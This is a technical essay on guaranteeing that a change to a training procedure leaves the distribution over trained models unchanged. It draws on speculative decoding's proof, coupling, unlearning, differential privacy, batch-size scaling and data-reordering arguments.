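# Preserving the distribution over trained models when training is changed

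## Speculative decoding's guarantee and the randomness of training

Training a neural network involves random choices, so a second run on the same data with the same code will usually produce a different model. The training procedure determines how probable each possible model is, and these probabilities make up the distribution over trained models, or model distribution for short.

Developers often change their training procedures, mostly to make them faster or cheaper, and a change may alter the resulting models in ways that nobody notices. It would help if some changes came with a guarantee that the new procedure produces every possible model with the same probability as the old one. Speculative decoding already has a guarantee of this form, but for generated texts rather than trained models. It makes a language model generate text two or three times faster and provably leaves the probability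 of every possible text unchanged. The proof takes a few lines and is the natural template for a guarantee about training.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It appends the token to the text and runs the model again. Users often adjust the probabilities first, for instance with a temperature setting that sharpens or flattens them, or with a rule that always takes the most probable token. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias point out in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023) that these variants all amount to ordinary sampling from an adjusted distribution, so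 one analysis covers them.

The process is slow because it is serial. The model cannot compute probabilities for the tenth token before the program has drawn the ninth, so ten tokens take ten runs of the model. In each run the hardware has to read essentially all the model's weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets) to produce one token, and Chordiya (2026) notes in *Lossless but Not Free* that a modern chip spends most of the run waiting for those reads. Checking guesses is much faster. If some fast process has guessed the next five tokens, the large model can compute its own probabilities at all five positions in a single run, since the text before each position is already there.

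### The accept-reject rule

Speculative decoding uses two models. The target is the large model whose distribution the output must follow, and the draft is a small, fast model that proposes tokens. Let p(x) be the probability that the target assigns to token x at the current position, and q(x) the probability that the draft assigns to it.

1. The draft samples a few tokens, one after another, from q.
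2. The target runs once over the whole guess and computes p at every position.
3. The algorithm goes through the guessed tokens from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). It always accepts a token to which the target gives at least as much probability as the draft does. A token that the draft overrates by a factor of two survives half the time.
4. At the first rejection the algorithm throws away the rest of the guess and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), the positive part of the difference. If it has accepted the whole guess, it draws one extra token from p, which the target has already computed.

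Each round runs the target once and yields at least one token. Leviathan and colleagues give an example in which a small target model, paired with an even smaller draft model, generated a 38-token sentence in nine runs of the target. They measured a speed-up of two to three times on T5-XXL, which has 11 billion weights. Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) developed the same method independently at DeepMind. Their paper, *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, reports a speed-up of 2 to 2.5 times on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights.

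Why does the output follow p? Take a single position and any token x. There are two ways in which x can come out. The draft may guess x and the algorithm accept it, which happens with probability

q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Or the algorithm may reject whatever the draft guessed and then draw x as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is 1 minus the sum of min(p, q) over all tokens. Since p sums to 1, this equals the sum of max(0, p − q) over all tokens, and that sum is also the number by which step 4 has to divide to turn the positive part into a proper distribution. The two cancel, and the second way contributes exactly max(0, p(x) − q(x)). Adding both gives

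min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

The same argument applies at each later position, whatever text comes before it, so by induction every complete text has the same probability as it would under the target model alone. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove this result for whole sequences in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*.

For example, suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, A, B and C, with p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and q = (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The draft model gives A too little probability and B too much.

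| Token | Target p | Draft q | Chance of acceptance once drafted | Drafted and accepted | Added as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The accepted guesses account for 0.7 of the probability. The remaining 0.3 comes from rejected guesses of B, and all of it goes to A, the only token for which p exceeds q. If the replacement were drawn from p itself, the output probabilities would be 0.35, 0.39 and 0.26, and B would be more likely than A.

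The rejection rate of 0.3 is also the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Here, the event "the token is A" has this largest difference, 0.5 − 0.2. For a finite list of outcomes, the distance equals half the sum of |p(x) − q(x)|, which here is half of 0.3 + 0.3 + 0. Leviathan and colleagues proved that the rejection rate always equals this distance. Yin and colleagues extended the result to whole texts, where the expected number of rejections is the sum of the expected distances at each position. They also showed that no other accept-or-replace rule of this kind can reject less often and still preserve the distribution.

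A bad draft model therefore affects only the speed. The proof holds for any q, and Leviathan and colleagues even tried a table that predicts each token from the one before it. When the table drafted for T5-XXL on translation, its acceptance rate was only about 0.2, but this still gave a 1.25x speed-up.

### The same distribution, a different text

Leviathan and colleagues describe their faster decoder as having "identical outputs". If the program always takes the top token, the outputs are indeed identical, at least with exact arithmetic. If it samples, each output has the same probability as before, but a particular request may well get a different text than it would have with the original decoder.

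A computer usually generates random numbers by a fixed formula from a starting number, the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence. Suppose that in the three-token example a seed gives 0.4 and then 0.3. Ordinary sampling lays the tokens end to end between 0 and 1, with A covering 0 to 0.5, so 0.4 picks A. Speculative decoding uses the 0.4 to sample the draft's guess. For the draft, A covers only 0 to 0.2 and B covers 0.2 to 0.8, so the guess is B. B has a 0.5 chance of acceptance, and because the second number, 0.3, is below 0.5, B becomes the output. The two methods have produced different tokens from the same seed, and the texts can differ completely from there. Across all seeds, though, each method still yields A half the time. Chen and colleagues say they cannot expect identical outputs, partly because the two methods process seeds differently.

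Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, regard this as a defect. A user who fixes the seed to reproduce a result will get different text as soon as someone updates the draft model. They propose a sampling method whose output depends on the seed and the target model but not on the draft model, though it rejects somewhat more of the draft's guesses. By their formula, the draft's guess in the three-token example would match the output about 65% of the time, compared with 70% under the standard rule. A sampling method can therefore preserve the particular output as well as the distribution, but the usual guarantee covers only the distribution.

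A second qualification is that the proof treats p and q as exact numbers, whereas computers round. Chen and colleagues therefore claim to preserve the distribution "within hardware numerics", and *Speculative Decoding*, a documentation page for the language-model software vLLM, states the same condition. Chordiya measured the effect of rounding on a laptop, without using speculative decoding. Running the last few tokens of a text through the model five at a time instead of one at a time shifted the scores behind the token probabilities by up to about 0.1, which was enough to change the top token where two candidates were nearly tied.

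Chordiya also compared about 9,200 tokens from speculative decoding with as many from ordinary sampling and found no detectable difference in token frequencies (p = 0.976 on a chi-squared test). A sample of that size could easily miss a small error in rare tokens. The proof is the main evidence for the guarantee, and the test is better read as a check that the code implements the rule correctly.

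### Training as a random draw

Training usually starts with random weights and adjusts them in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a small batch of examples, works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the error on that batch, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so an early difference affects every later step.

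The starting weights are random, and so is the order of the data, since the program shuffles the examples before cutting them into batches. Many procedures use dropout, which sets randomly chosen internal values of the network to zero at each step. Training on images often distorts them at random. Language models may also go through reinforcement learning, in which the model generates texts (called rollouts), a scoring rule rates them, and training makes the better-rated texts more likely. The model samples each rollout token by token, so developers can use speculative decoding during training too.

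*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) classes ingredients like these as algorithmic sources of randomness, which designers include on purpose, as distinct from sources in the hardware and software that run the training. The contributions of different sources overlap. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports on an image generator trained repeatedly, varying one source at a time. Varying only the data order reproduced 51% of the full spread in the quality score, varying only the starting weights reproduced 67%, and varying only the random noise that this kind of training adds at each step reproduced 77%. Fixing one source therefore removes much less of the variation than its share might suggest.

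A training procedure is everything fixed before a run starts: the data, the code, the settings, and the rule for drawing the random choices. A run is one execution of the procedure and yields one trained model. The seed is the number that fixes a run's programmed random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Under these definitions, the seed is not part of the procedure. For example, the procedure may specify that every order of the examples is equally likely, and the seed picks one order. A company that trains a single model with seed 42 has made one draw from the distribution over trained models, as it would have with any other seed.

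In symbols, let ω stand for all the random choices in a run and T(ω) for the model that the run yields. The model distribution assigns to every set S of possible models the probability

P(S) = Pr[T(ω) is in S].

The definition uses sets because any exact list of billions of weights will almost certainly never occur. Useful sets include "models that answer this question correctly" and "models that refuse this request". Total variation distance is still the largest difference between the probabilities that two training procedures give to any set of models. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the data. Earlier methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data ignored the fact that the same dataset can yield different models.

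In simple settings, fixing the random seed determines the trained model. The small image classifiers in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) have separate seeds for starting weights, data order and image distortions, and repeated runs with all three fixed produce the same network. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that such results also require the rest of the computing environment to be the same.

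Large training runs often fail that condition because of how computers add. They keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors, the chips on which most training runs, split large sums into parts and combine them in an order that can depend on timing. The seed doesn't control this order or the further software causes listed in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), such as programs that choose automatically among several algorithms for one operation.

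These discrepancies matter because they can grow beyond the last digits during training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started three training runs of a language model with one billion weights, using the same seed, code and starting weights. After one step, nearly all the blocks of weights differed between the runs, by a few parts in a million overall. After 100 steps, the difference had grown to about 2%. They also repeated one run in full from its original seed, on their own hardware and software. The resulting model was 94% as far from the original, measured in weights, as a model trained from a different seed. The seed clearly did not determine the model's weights, though this was a single rerun, and distance in weights is a crude measure because networks with very different weights can behave almost alike.

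According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), however, careful seeding and deterministic settings can make training repeatable on one platform and one software release, though generally not across different chips or versions. Developers can therefore suppress much of the hardware variation if they accept slower training, which is expensive at large scale.

### Randomness with and without a known law

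Cooper, Frankle and De Sa (2022), in *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code*, give the clearest reason to separate programmed choices from hardware effects, even though both make one run differ from the next. They call a process non-deterministic if the same inputs can produce different outputs, and stochastic if probability theory can also describe those outputs. Shuffling a dataset is stochastic because the code specifies how likely each order is. Their example of a process that is non-deterministic but not stochastic is how PyTorch, a widely used training library, decides while running how best to execute the code. Nobody has specified how often it will make each choice. People can still apply probability to such behaviour, but Cooper and colleagues warn that nothing ensures their conclusions will be sound.

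Probability seems to apply to anything uncertain, including the timing of a chip, so the distinction is perhaps better drawn by whether the probabilities are known and stable. Nobody knows how likely a large cluster is to add its partial sums in any particular order, and nothing keeps those probabilities constant. They might shift with the load on the machines or with a software update.

A guarantee that two distributions are equal requires both to be well defined. The proof for speculative decoding relies on a random number whose distribution is known. The algorithm draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and accepts a token if the number is below p(x)/q(x), so it accepts with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). If an unknown timing effect decided acceptance instead, the output might still follow p, but no calculation could show that it did.

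A proof about training can therefore cover the programmed random choices, but it has to make an assumption about the hardware, such as that the arithmetic is exact or that its irregularities have the same effect before and after the change. Speculative decoding's guarantee has a similar condition: it holds "within hardware numerics". The condition matters more in training, because a rounding difference in the first step can lead to a different model, and a change made for speed may well alter the order of the arithmetic.

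Even so, a rounding difference that changes every run need not shift the distribution by much. In the three-token example, switching methods changed one seed's output from A to B but left the overall probabilities unchanged. Rounding could plausibly affect training runs in roughly the same way, but nobody has a theorem for this comparable to the one for tokens.

The baseline procedure is the training procedure before a change. The changed procedure is equal in distribution to the baseline if both give every set of models the same probability, even though a given seed may yield different models under the two procedures. The accept-reject rule cannot guarantee this equality by accepting or rejecting whole models instead of tokens, because it requires the ratio p(x)/q(x) for each item x. A language model computes the probability of any token directly, but nobody can compute the probability that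 a training procedure yields a particular model.

The guarantee would have to come from earlier random choices whose probabilities people can write down, such as the order of the examples or the tokens of a rollout. If a change preserves the joint distribution of all those choices, and the rest of training uses them in the same way, then the distribution of the resulting models stays the same. How many useful changes to training meet that condition, and can any of them produce models faster from the same distribution, as speculative decoding does with tokens?

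## What must stay the same, and how closely

Most people care about what a trained model does rather than the values of its weights. A guarantee about a change to training could cover the weights, the function they compute from inputs to outputs, a few measured behaviours, or only the average output over all the models that training might produce. The choice matters because the average output can stay the same while the models change a great deal.

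### Weights, functions and measured behaviours

The distribution over weights is the most detailed of the four. A model's weights determine its function, and the function determines every behaviour, so if two training procedures produce the same distribution over weights, the other three distributions are also the same.

The distribution over functions is coarser, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A layer of a neural network consists of units, each of which adds up weighted inputs and passes the result on. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output the same for every input. Suppose a developer adds a final step to training that sorts the ten units of a layer by the size of their weights. If the baseline treats all units alike, its units end up sorted in one of every 3,628,800 runs on average,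 while the new procedure always sorts them. The two distributions over weights therefore hardly overlap, even though the distribution over functions is unchanged.

In *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks*, Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues (2023) describe a training run as a random draw of weights and therefore of a function. They warn that models with the same accuracy need not compute the same function. Among their runs of a small image classifier, two models had similar accuracy and disagreed about equally often with the averaged prediction of the other runs, but one was unsure of its answers more often.

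Equality over functions is enough for a model that people will only run, but it may not be enough if training continues. In one common type of network, a developer can multiply a unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten without changing any output, but the next training step will then change the function differently. Anyone who plans to train the model further needs equality over weights and over whatever else carries over to the next stage, such as the running averages that many training algorithms keep.

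A measured behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, has a distribution across training runs. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define this distribution alongside the one over weights, and it is the easier one to estimate. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attribute-to-Delete* that comparing weights directly would mean comparing distributions in a space with millions or billions of dimensions, so researchers usually compare outputs. However, each measurement covers only one behaviour, and separate distributions do not show how behaviours combine in a model. Suppose that half of all models fail a test of honesty and half fail a test of caution. Half of the models have neither fault if the same models fail both tests, but every model has one if different models fail each test. The distribution of each score is the same in both cases.

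### Why the average is too weak

Suppose that under one training procedure, every model complies with a certain request half the time. Under another, half of the models always comply and the other half never do. Average compliance across models is 50% in both cases, but repeating the request to the same model gives mixed results under the first procedure and consistent results under the second.

| | Every model complies half the time | Half the models always comply, half never do |
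|---|---|---|
| Average compliance | 50% | 50% |
| One model complies with both of two requests | 25% | 50% |
| One model complies with exactly one of two | 50% | 0% |
| One model complies at least once in ten | 99.9% | 50% |

The averages would be enough only if every request went to a freshly trained model. Speculative decoding does draw a new text for each request. But a company that trains one model and sends it millions of requests has drawn only one model, and all the answers depend on it.

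*The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) uses two coins to make the same point about predictions. One coin is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody knows which. Each gives heads with probability 0.5 on a single flip, but the probability of two heads in a row is 0.25 for the fair coin and 0.5 for the other. Someone who wants as many heads as possible should flip the unknown coin once, keep it if it lands heads and otherwise switch to the fair one. The single-flip probabilities alone are not enough to tell that this plan is good. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) applies the idea to images. Joint predictions about several images can distinguish an image that is truly ambiguous from one that the network has too little data to judge, which a prediction about one image cannot do.

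Osband and colleagues also compared seven methods of making predictions with neural networks. The methods were nearly tied on single predictions, with error scores from 0.122 to 0.130, but their scores on ten predictions at once ranged from 0.947 to 1.375. Performance on a decision task correlated with these joint scores, but not significantly with the single-prediction scores. The experiment concerns a method's uncertainty about the world rather than variation between training runs, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

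Averages can also hide differences between runs. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues looked for the training example whose removal would change the model's prediction most. Removing one example shifted the average prediction most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run. They found examples like the second among images of handwritten digits, and retraining without those images confirmed that the variance changed a lot and the average only a little.

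### Ranking the guarantees

Let P be the distribution over models under baseline training and P′ the distribution after the change. The table lists five guarantees, roughly from strongest to weakest. The last column shows what share of models could have a harmful property after the change if 0.1% of baseline models have it.

| Guarantee | Condition | Possible share after the change |
|---|---|---|
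| Same model, bit for bit | Every seed yields exactly the model that it yielded before | 0.1%, with the same seeds affected |
| Equality in distribution | P′(S) = P(S) for every set S of models | 0.1% |
| Closeness up to a factor of 1.01 | P′(S) and P(S) differ by at most this factor for every S | 0.099% to 0.101% |
| Total variation distance of at most 1% | P′(S) and P(S) differ by at most 0.01 for every S | 0% to 1.1% |
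| Equality of one score's distribution | P′(S) = P(S), but only for sets that the score defines | Anything, unless the score detects the property |

The last row, equality of one score's distribution, is hard to place because it is exact for that score but leaves every other property open. Georgiev and colleagues describe a test with this weakness from research on removing data from models. The test checks whether a model treats the deleted examples like examples it never saw, and a classifier that answers at random would pass.

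The difference between the third and fourth rows matters most for rare harms. An additive bound of 1% is tight for a property that half the models have, since the share can move only to 49% or 51%. For a property that one model in a thousand has, the same bound lets the share rise from 0.1% to 1.1%, an elevenfold increase. Under a multiplicative bound, the allowed change shrinks with the probability. A multiplicative bound is also the stronger condition. A factor of 1.01 implies an additive bound of 1%, because no probability exceeds 1, but no additive bound implies a multiplicative one.

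Multiplicative bounds are correspondingly harder to get. If the new procedure can yield even one model that the baseline never could, no factor will do, since multiplying zero by anything gives zero. The usual remedy is to allow a small additive term as well:

P′(S) ≤ e^ε × P(S) + δ, and the same with P and P′ exchanged.

The factor is e^ε, which is about 1 + ε when ε is small. δ has to be far smaller than the probability of the rarest harm anyone worries about. With a factor of 1.01 and a δ of 0.001%, a risk of 0.1% can rise to 0.102%. With a δ of 1%, the bound is hardly better than a bound on total variation distance alone.

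### Coupling

The table treats P and P′ as separate lists of probabilities. Developers often compare two procedures by running both with the same seed, which draws a pair of models, one from each distribution. A coupling is any way of drawing such a pair so that the first model, taken alone, has distribution P and the second, taken alone, has distribution P′.

Suppose a baseline training procedure flips a coin and yields model A on heads and model B on tails. A changed procedure could use the same coin in the same way and always agree with the baseline, swap the two models and never agree, or flip a separate coin and agree half the time. In all three cases it yields A and B with probability one half each, so its distribution equals the baseline's. A developer who repeats an old seed after a change and gets a different model has therefore learned very little about whether the distribution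 changed.

Agreement between old and new runs is more informative. *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai and colleagues, 2021) builds on two standard facts. In any coupling of two distributions, the two draws differ with probability at least the total variation distance, and there is always a maximal coupling, in which they differ with exactly that probability. So if old and new runs yield the same model for 99% of seeds, the total variation distance between their distributions is at most 1%.

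The accept-reject rule of speculative decoding is a maximal coupling between the drafted token and the final token, because its rejection rate equals the total variation distance between their distributions.

### Properties that nobody can measure

If two training procedures produce the same distribution over models, then any property determined by a model's weights also has the same distribution under both, including properties nobody has thought to test. For any such property f, the models whose value of f falls in a given range form a set, and the two procedures give every set of models the same probability. In general, this argument applies only to sets that have a well-defined probability. Here every set does, because a computer stores each weight with finitely many digits, so there are only finitely many possible models.

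The argument holds even if no one can compute f or agree on its definition. If there is a fact about whether a model would deceive its users in some unusual situation, then both procedures are equally likely to produce a model that would. This makes the guarantee attractive for properties like a model's values, because developers can only test the situations they think of, and comparing test scores before and after a change covers only those situations.

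The guarantee covers properties that depend on events after training, such as what users ask, provided the change affects those events only through the model. It doesn't cover facts about how the model came about, such as its cost, or comparisons with one particular earlier model, even one that somebody has already audited. Equality preserves faults as well as good properties, so if 5% of the baseline's models would deceive their users, 5% of the new ones would too.

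If the two distributions match only approximately, with a total variation distance of at most 1%, the probability that a model has any given property differs by at most one percentage point, and the average of any score between 0 and 1 differs by at most 0.01. The average of a quantity with no upper limit can differ by any amount. For example, if an extra 1% of models each caused a billion dollars of damage, the expected damage would rise by ten million dollars.

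### Many small changes

If each new version of a training procedure produces the same distribution over trained models as the version before it, the last version produces the same distribution as the first, however many changes were made. Exact changes to different stages of one run also preserve the distribution when combined, provided that each stage gives the correct distribution for every model it might receive from the stage before.

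Distances can add up over successive changes. If each of k changes moves the distribution by at most ρ, the triangle inequality limits the total to kρ, and the total can reach this limit. Suppose that 0.1% of the baseline's models have a harmful property and that each change adds one percentage point. A reviewer who compares each version only with the one before it and tolerates a distance of 1% will approve them all, and after 20 changes 20.1% of the models will have the property. After 100 changes, the limit is 100%, which rules nothing out. Later changes may well cancel earlier ones, but a bound on the size of each change gives no reason to expect that.

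Factors multiply, which gives a much tighter bound on rare events. Twenty changes that each keep a probability within a factor of 1.01 keep it within a factor of 1.22 overall, so a risk of 0.1% can rise to at most 0.122%. After 100 changes, it can rise to at most about 0.27%.

Errors also accumulate within a single run. If training calls a fast but slightly wrong sampler 100,000 times, and each call has a 0.001% chance of returning something the correct sampler would never return, the chance of this happening at least once is 63%. The two model distributions could be that far apart. An approximation whose error looks negligible at each step may therefore not let us conclude anything useful about the finished model, whereas an exact step adds no error however many times it runs.

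### Unlearning and differential privacy

Research on machine unlearning already uses equality in distribution as a standard. Unlearning means removing the influence of particular records from a trained model, for example because privacy law gives people the right to have their data deleted. The sure method is to retrain without the record, which is expensive. *Making AI Forget You* (2019) defines a deletion operation as one whose result has the same distribution as a model trained without the record. Ullah and colleagues call the requirement exact unlearning and state it for every event S:

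Pr[train with the record, then unlearn it: the result is in S] = Pr[train without the record: the result is in S].

The two sides of the equation involve quite different computations. For example, the unlearning algorithm of Ullah and colleagues often returns its starting model unchanged and still satisfies the equation.

The definition of unlearning in *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) covers both the model and any information the algorithm keeps for later use. The paper also defines a weaker version that covers only the model. The same choice arises when training is changed. Equality over the model is enough if training ends there, but a run that continues also needs equality over the training algorithm's saved state.

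The 2019 definition requires that the choice of which record to delete be independent of the trained model, because equality in distribution can fail once someone has seen the model and acted on what they saw. Suppose that training yields model A or B with equal probability, with or without a certain record. Returning the original model is then a valid way to unlearn that record. But if the record's owner asks for deletion only when the model is A, the model after a deletion will always be A, whereas retraining would give B half the time.

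Georgiev and colleagues say that exact unlearning for large neural networks often takes too much computation or lowers accuracy too much, so researchers use an approximate version, with the retrained distribution as the reference and the bound in ε and δ given above.

That form of bound comes from differential privacy, which limits how much the model distribution can change when one record in the training data changes. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, a differentially private training procedure satisfies, for every set S,

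Pr[the model trained on D is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[the model trained on D′ is in S] + δ.

An observer who sees the model can then learn little about whether the record was in the data. An additive bound would not be enough. Suppose a program publishes one record chosen at random from a million. Changing a single record moves its output distribution by only one part in a million in total variation distance, yet the program exposes somebody's data every time it runs. Ullah and colleagues likewise note that some algorithms with a small total variation distance may protect privacy poorly.

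A guarantee about a training change usually compares two procedures on the same dataset, whereas differential privacy compares runs of a single procedure when the dataset changes. Differential privacy therefore applies directly when the training change just adds or drops a few records. If a procedure satisfies the bound with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0, dropping 20 records can change the probability that the trained model has any given property by a factor of at most 1.22.

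### Batch-size scaling, an approximate case

The best-known attempt to change training while keeping the resulting models much the same concerns batch size. Larger batches let more chips work in parallel, so training finishes sooner. They also average out more of the randomness in each step, and the run takes fewer steps over the same data. Scaling rules make up for both effects by adjusting other settings, mainly the learning rate, which determines how far each step moves the weights. For stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method, the rule is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size.

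The justification uses a stochastic differential equation, which describes a quantity that drifts while random noise continually pushes it about. In the equation that approximates stochastic gradient descent, the noise depends on the learning rate η and the batch size B only through the ratio η/B, so doubling both leaves the equation unchanged. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026) explain in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* that the equation then predicts the same distribution over weights after the same amount of data.

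Real training moves in separate steps, however, and a single weight is enough to show the difference. Let the error be w²/2, so that each step subtracts η times w, and suppose all examples are identical, so there is no noise. Starting from w = 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, two steps lead to 0.9 and then 0.81. With the batch and the learning rate doubled, one step leads to 0.8. The results differ because the second small step starts from a weight that has already moved. They are close but never equal, so the total variation distance between the two distributions over weights is 1, the largest possible.

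A theorem about such rules needs a different notion of closeness. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, study Adam, a widely used training algorithm that adapts the step size for each weight. If the batch grows by a factor κ, their rule multiplies the learning rate by the square root of κ and adjusts Adam's other settings to match. They prove, under assumptions about the error and the noise, that the expected value of any suitably smooth score then differs between the two procedures by at most

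C × (1 + κ) × η²,

where C depends on the score but not on the learning rate. This is stronger than matching average outputs. The square of a model's probability of complying is also a smooth score, for example, and it would tell apart the two procedures in the compliance example. But the theorem does not say how large C is, the bound grows with the batch, and yes-or-no properties fall outside it. Malladi and colleagues note that even accuracy is not covered, because it jumps as the weights change.

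In their experiments, accuracy differed between batch sizes of 256 and 8,192 by up to 3% on a small image dataset and by at most 1.5% in larger experiments. Agreement this close is useful to someone who wants a fast run of similar quality, but it is far from equality in distribution.

Later results have been less favourable. Dang and colleagues derived a rule of this kind for Muon, a newer training algorithm, and tested it on a language model trained on 1.7 billion tokens. With batches of a million tokens or more, it did worse than leaving all the settings unchanged. They also tried hundreds of other rules, and the best one for the language model differed from the best one for an image classifier. Part of the problem seems to be that different directions in the space of weights need different adjustments. In another test, they enlarged the batch 16-fold partway through training and measured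 the resulting loss gap after a further 8% of training. Keeping the small batches in the 768 directions, out of about 85 million, where the loss is most sharply curved removed 35% to 59.5% of this gap, except when the switch came near the end of training. Choosing 768 directions at random changed the gap by at most 3%. These tests compared losses rather than whole distributions. A consistent difference in loss shows that a rule fails to preserve the distribution, but equal losses would not have shown that it succeeds.

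### Rounding

A proof that two training procedures give exactly the same distribution over models usually assumes exact arithmetic. If a faster program adds the same numbers in a different order, rounding can make the same seed produce a different model. The proof then applies only to idealised versions of the two procedures. The distance between the real distributions is at most the sum of each one's distance from its idealised version, but those distances are unknown.

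Total variation distance over weights is a poor measure of how much a change to training matters. If two procedures never produce exactly the same weights, the distance between them is 1, the maximum, even if their models behave almost identically. It makes more sense to measure how far the distribution of functions or behaviours has moved. Comparing runs with the same seed is not enough to determine this. The probability that paired runs differ is an upper limit on the total variation distance, but runs that drift apart through rounding, like those of Chang and colleagues, almost always differ, so the limit is too close to 1 to be useful.

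Computers also don't produce ideal random numbers. If a sampler uses random numbers with 24 binary digits, each acceptance probability can be off by about 0.00000006. Over a billion sampled tokens, these errors add up to more than 1, so their sum gives no useful bound, although the real effect is probably negligible. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, fewer than the 6.2 billion ways to order 13 examples. A procedure with such a seed can therefore produce at most 4.3 billion models, and a new procedure that uses its random numbers differently may produce an almost entirely different set. Equality in distribution is a claim about ideal random numbers, and in practice people rely on the generator being close enough to ideal.

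The proof still holds with rounding errors if a change affects only how the program generates its random choices. In the formula P(S) = Pr[T(ω) is in S], T can be any function of the random choices ω, including the one a computer evaluates with rounding errors. If ω has the same distribution as before, so do the models the computer actually produces. The computer must, however, produce the same model from the same ω every time, or at least produce each model from that ω with the same probability before and after the change.

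## Reordering training data without changing its sampling law

The order of the training data is a good place to look for changes that preserve the model distribution, because the probability of each order is easy to write down. The sampling law is the rule that assigns a probability to each order, or to each choice of examples. In the textbook design, a uniform shuffle makes every order equally likely, and the starting weights and other random choices are independent of the order. In practice, developers often read files in whatever sequence is fast, group texts by length or put easy texts first. A short argument shows which of these changes preserve the model distribution.

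### The invariance result

As before, let ω stand for all the random choices in a run and T(ω) for the model that the run yields. Suppose a change replaces ω with g(ω), where g is some fixed rule, and then trains exactly as before. A seed that used to yield T(ω) now yields T(g(ω)). If g(ω) has the same joint distribution as ω, then for every set S of models

P′(S) = Pr[T(g(ω)) is in S] = Pr[T(ω) is in S] = P(S).

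The middle step holds because T is the same function on both sides and its two inputs have the same distribution. This result is derived from the definition of the model distribution rather than found by experiment, and it assumes nothing about the network, the training algorithm or the data.

The joint distribution of all the random choices has to match. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes a case where it did not. SmolLM3, an open language model with 3 billion weights, did not fit in the memory of one chip, so the developers split it between two, and each chip drew the starting weights for its own part. A bug gave both chips the same seed. Each chip's weights had the right distribution on their own, but the two sets were correlated. The training loss looked fine, but after about a trillion tokens the model scored worse on tests than an older model with 1.7 billion weights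 had at the same point, and the team restarted the run.

### A toy learner

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and each training example x moves w halfway towards x. The examples are 0, 0 and 8, in uniformly random order. If 8 comes first, w rises to 4, then falls to 2 and then 1. If 8 comes second, w ends at 2, and if it comes last, w ends at 4. The final weight is therefore 1, 2 or 4, with probability one third each.

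Suppose the program reverses every order before training. Seeds that yielded 1 now yield 4 and vice versa, while the rest still yield 2. Two thirds of the seeds produce a different model, but the distribution is exactly the same.

Sorting the examples in ascending order instead always puts 8 last, so w always ends at 4. The total variation distance from the baseline distribution is 2/3. Inspecting a single model from the sorted procedure would not reveal this difference, because a third of baseline runs also end at 4.

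### Which reorderings pass

If the baseline shuffles uniformly, a reordering rule preserves the law exactly when it maps the uniform distribution over orders to itself. A deterministic rule does this exactly when no two orders lead to the same new order, so that the old order can be recovered from the new one. Reversing the order therefore preserves the law, since a second reversal restores the original, but sorting does not, since it turns every order into the same one.

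A reordering rule can depend on what the examples contain and still preserve the sampling law. For example, a rule that finds the longest and shortest texts in the dataset and swaps them wherever they fall preserves the law, because applying it twice restores the original order. Ignoring content is also not enough to make a rule safe. A program that always reads the same file from top to bottom ignores content, but it fails because it produces only one order.

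A rule may also use its own random numbers. Such a rule passes if, given a uniformly random order, it returns every order with equal probability. For example, a rule that sorts the data and then shuffles it uniformly passes, because the shuffle erases the sorted order.

Many programs choose the next example during training. A program can use everything it has computed so far, including the current weights, to choose a position in a shuffled list, and the next example is still equally likely to be any of those remaining, provided the choice does not depend on the contents of the unseen examples. Similarly, a player turning over cards from a shuffled, face-down deck can take the next card from the top, the bottom, or a position chosen based on the cards already seen, and every remaining card is equally likely to come next.

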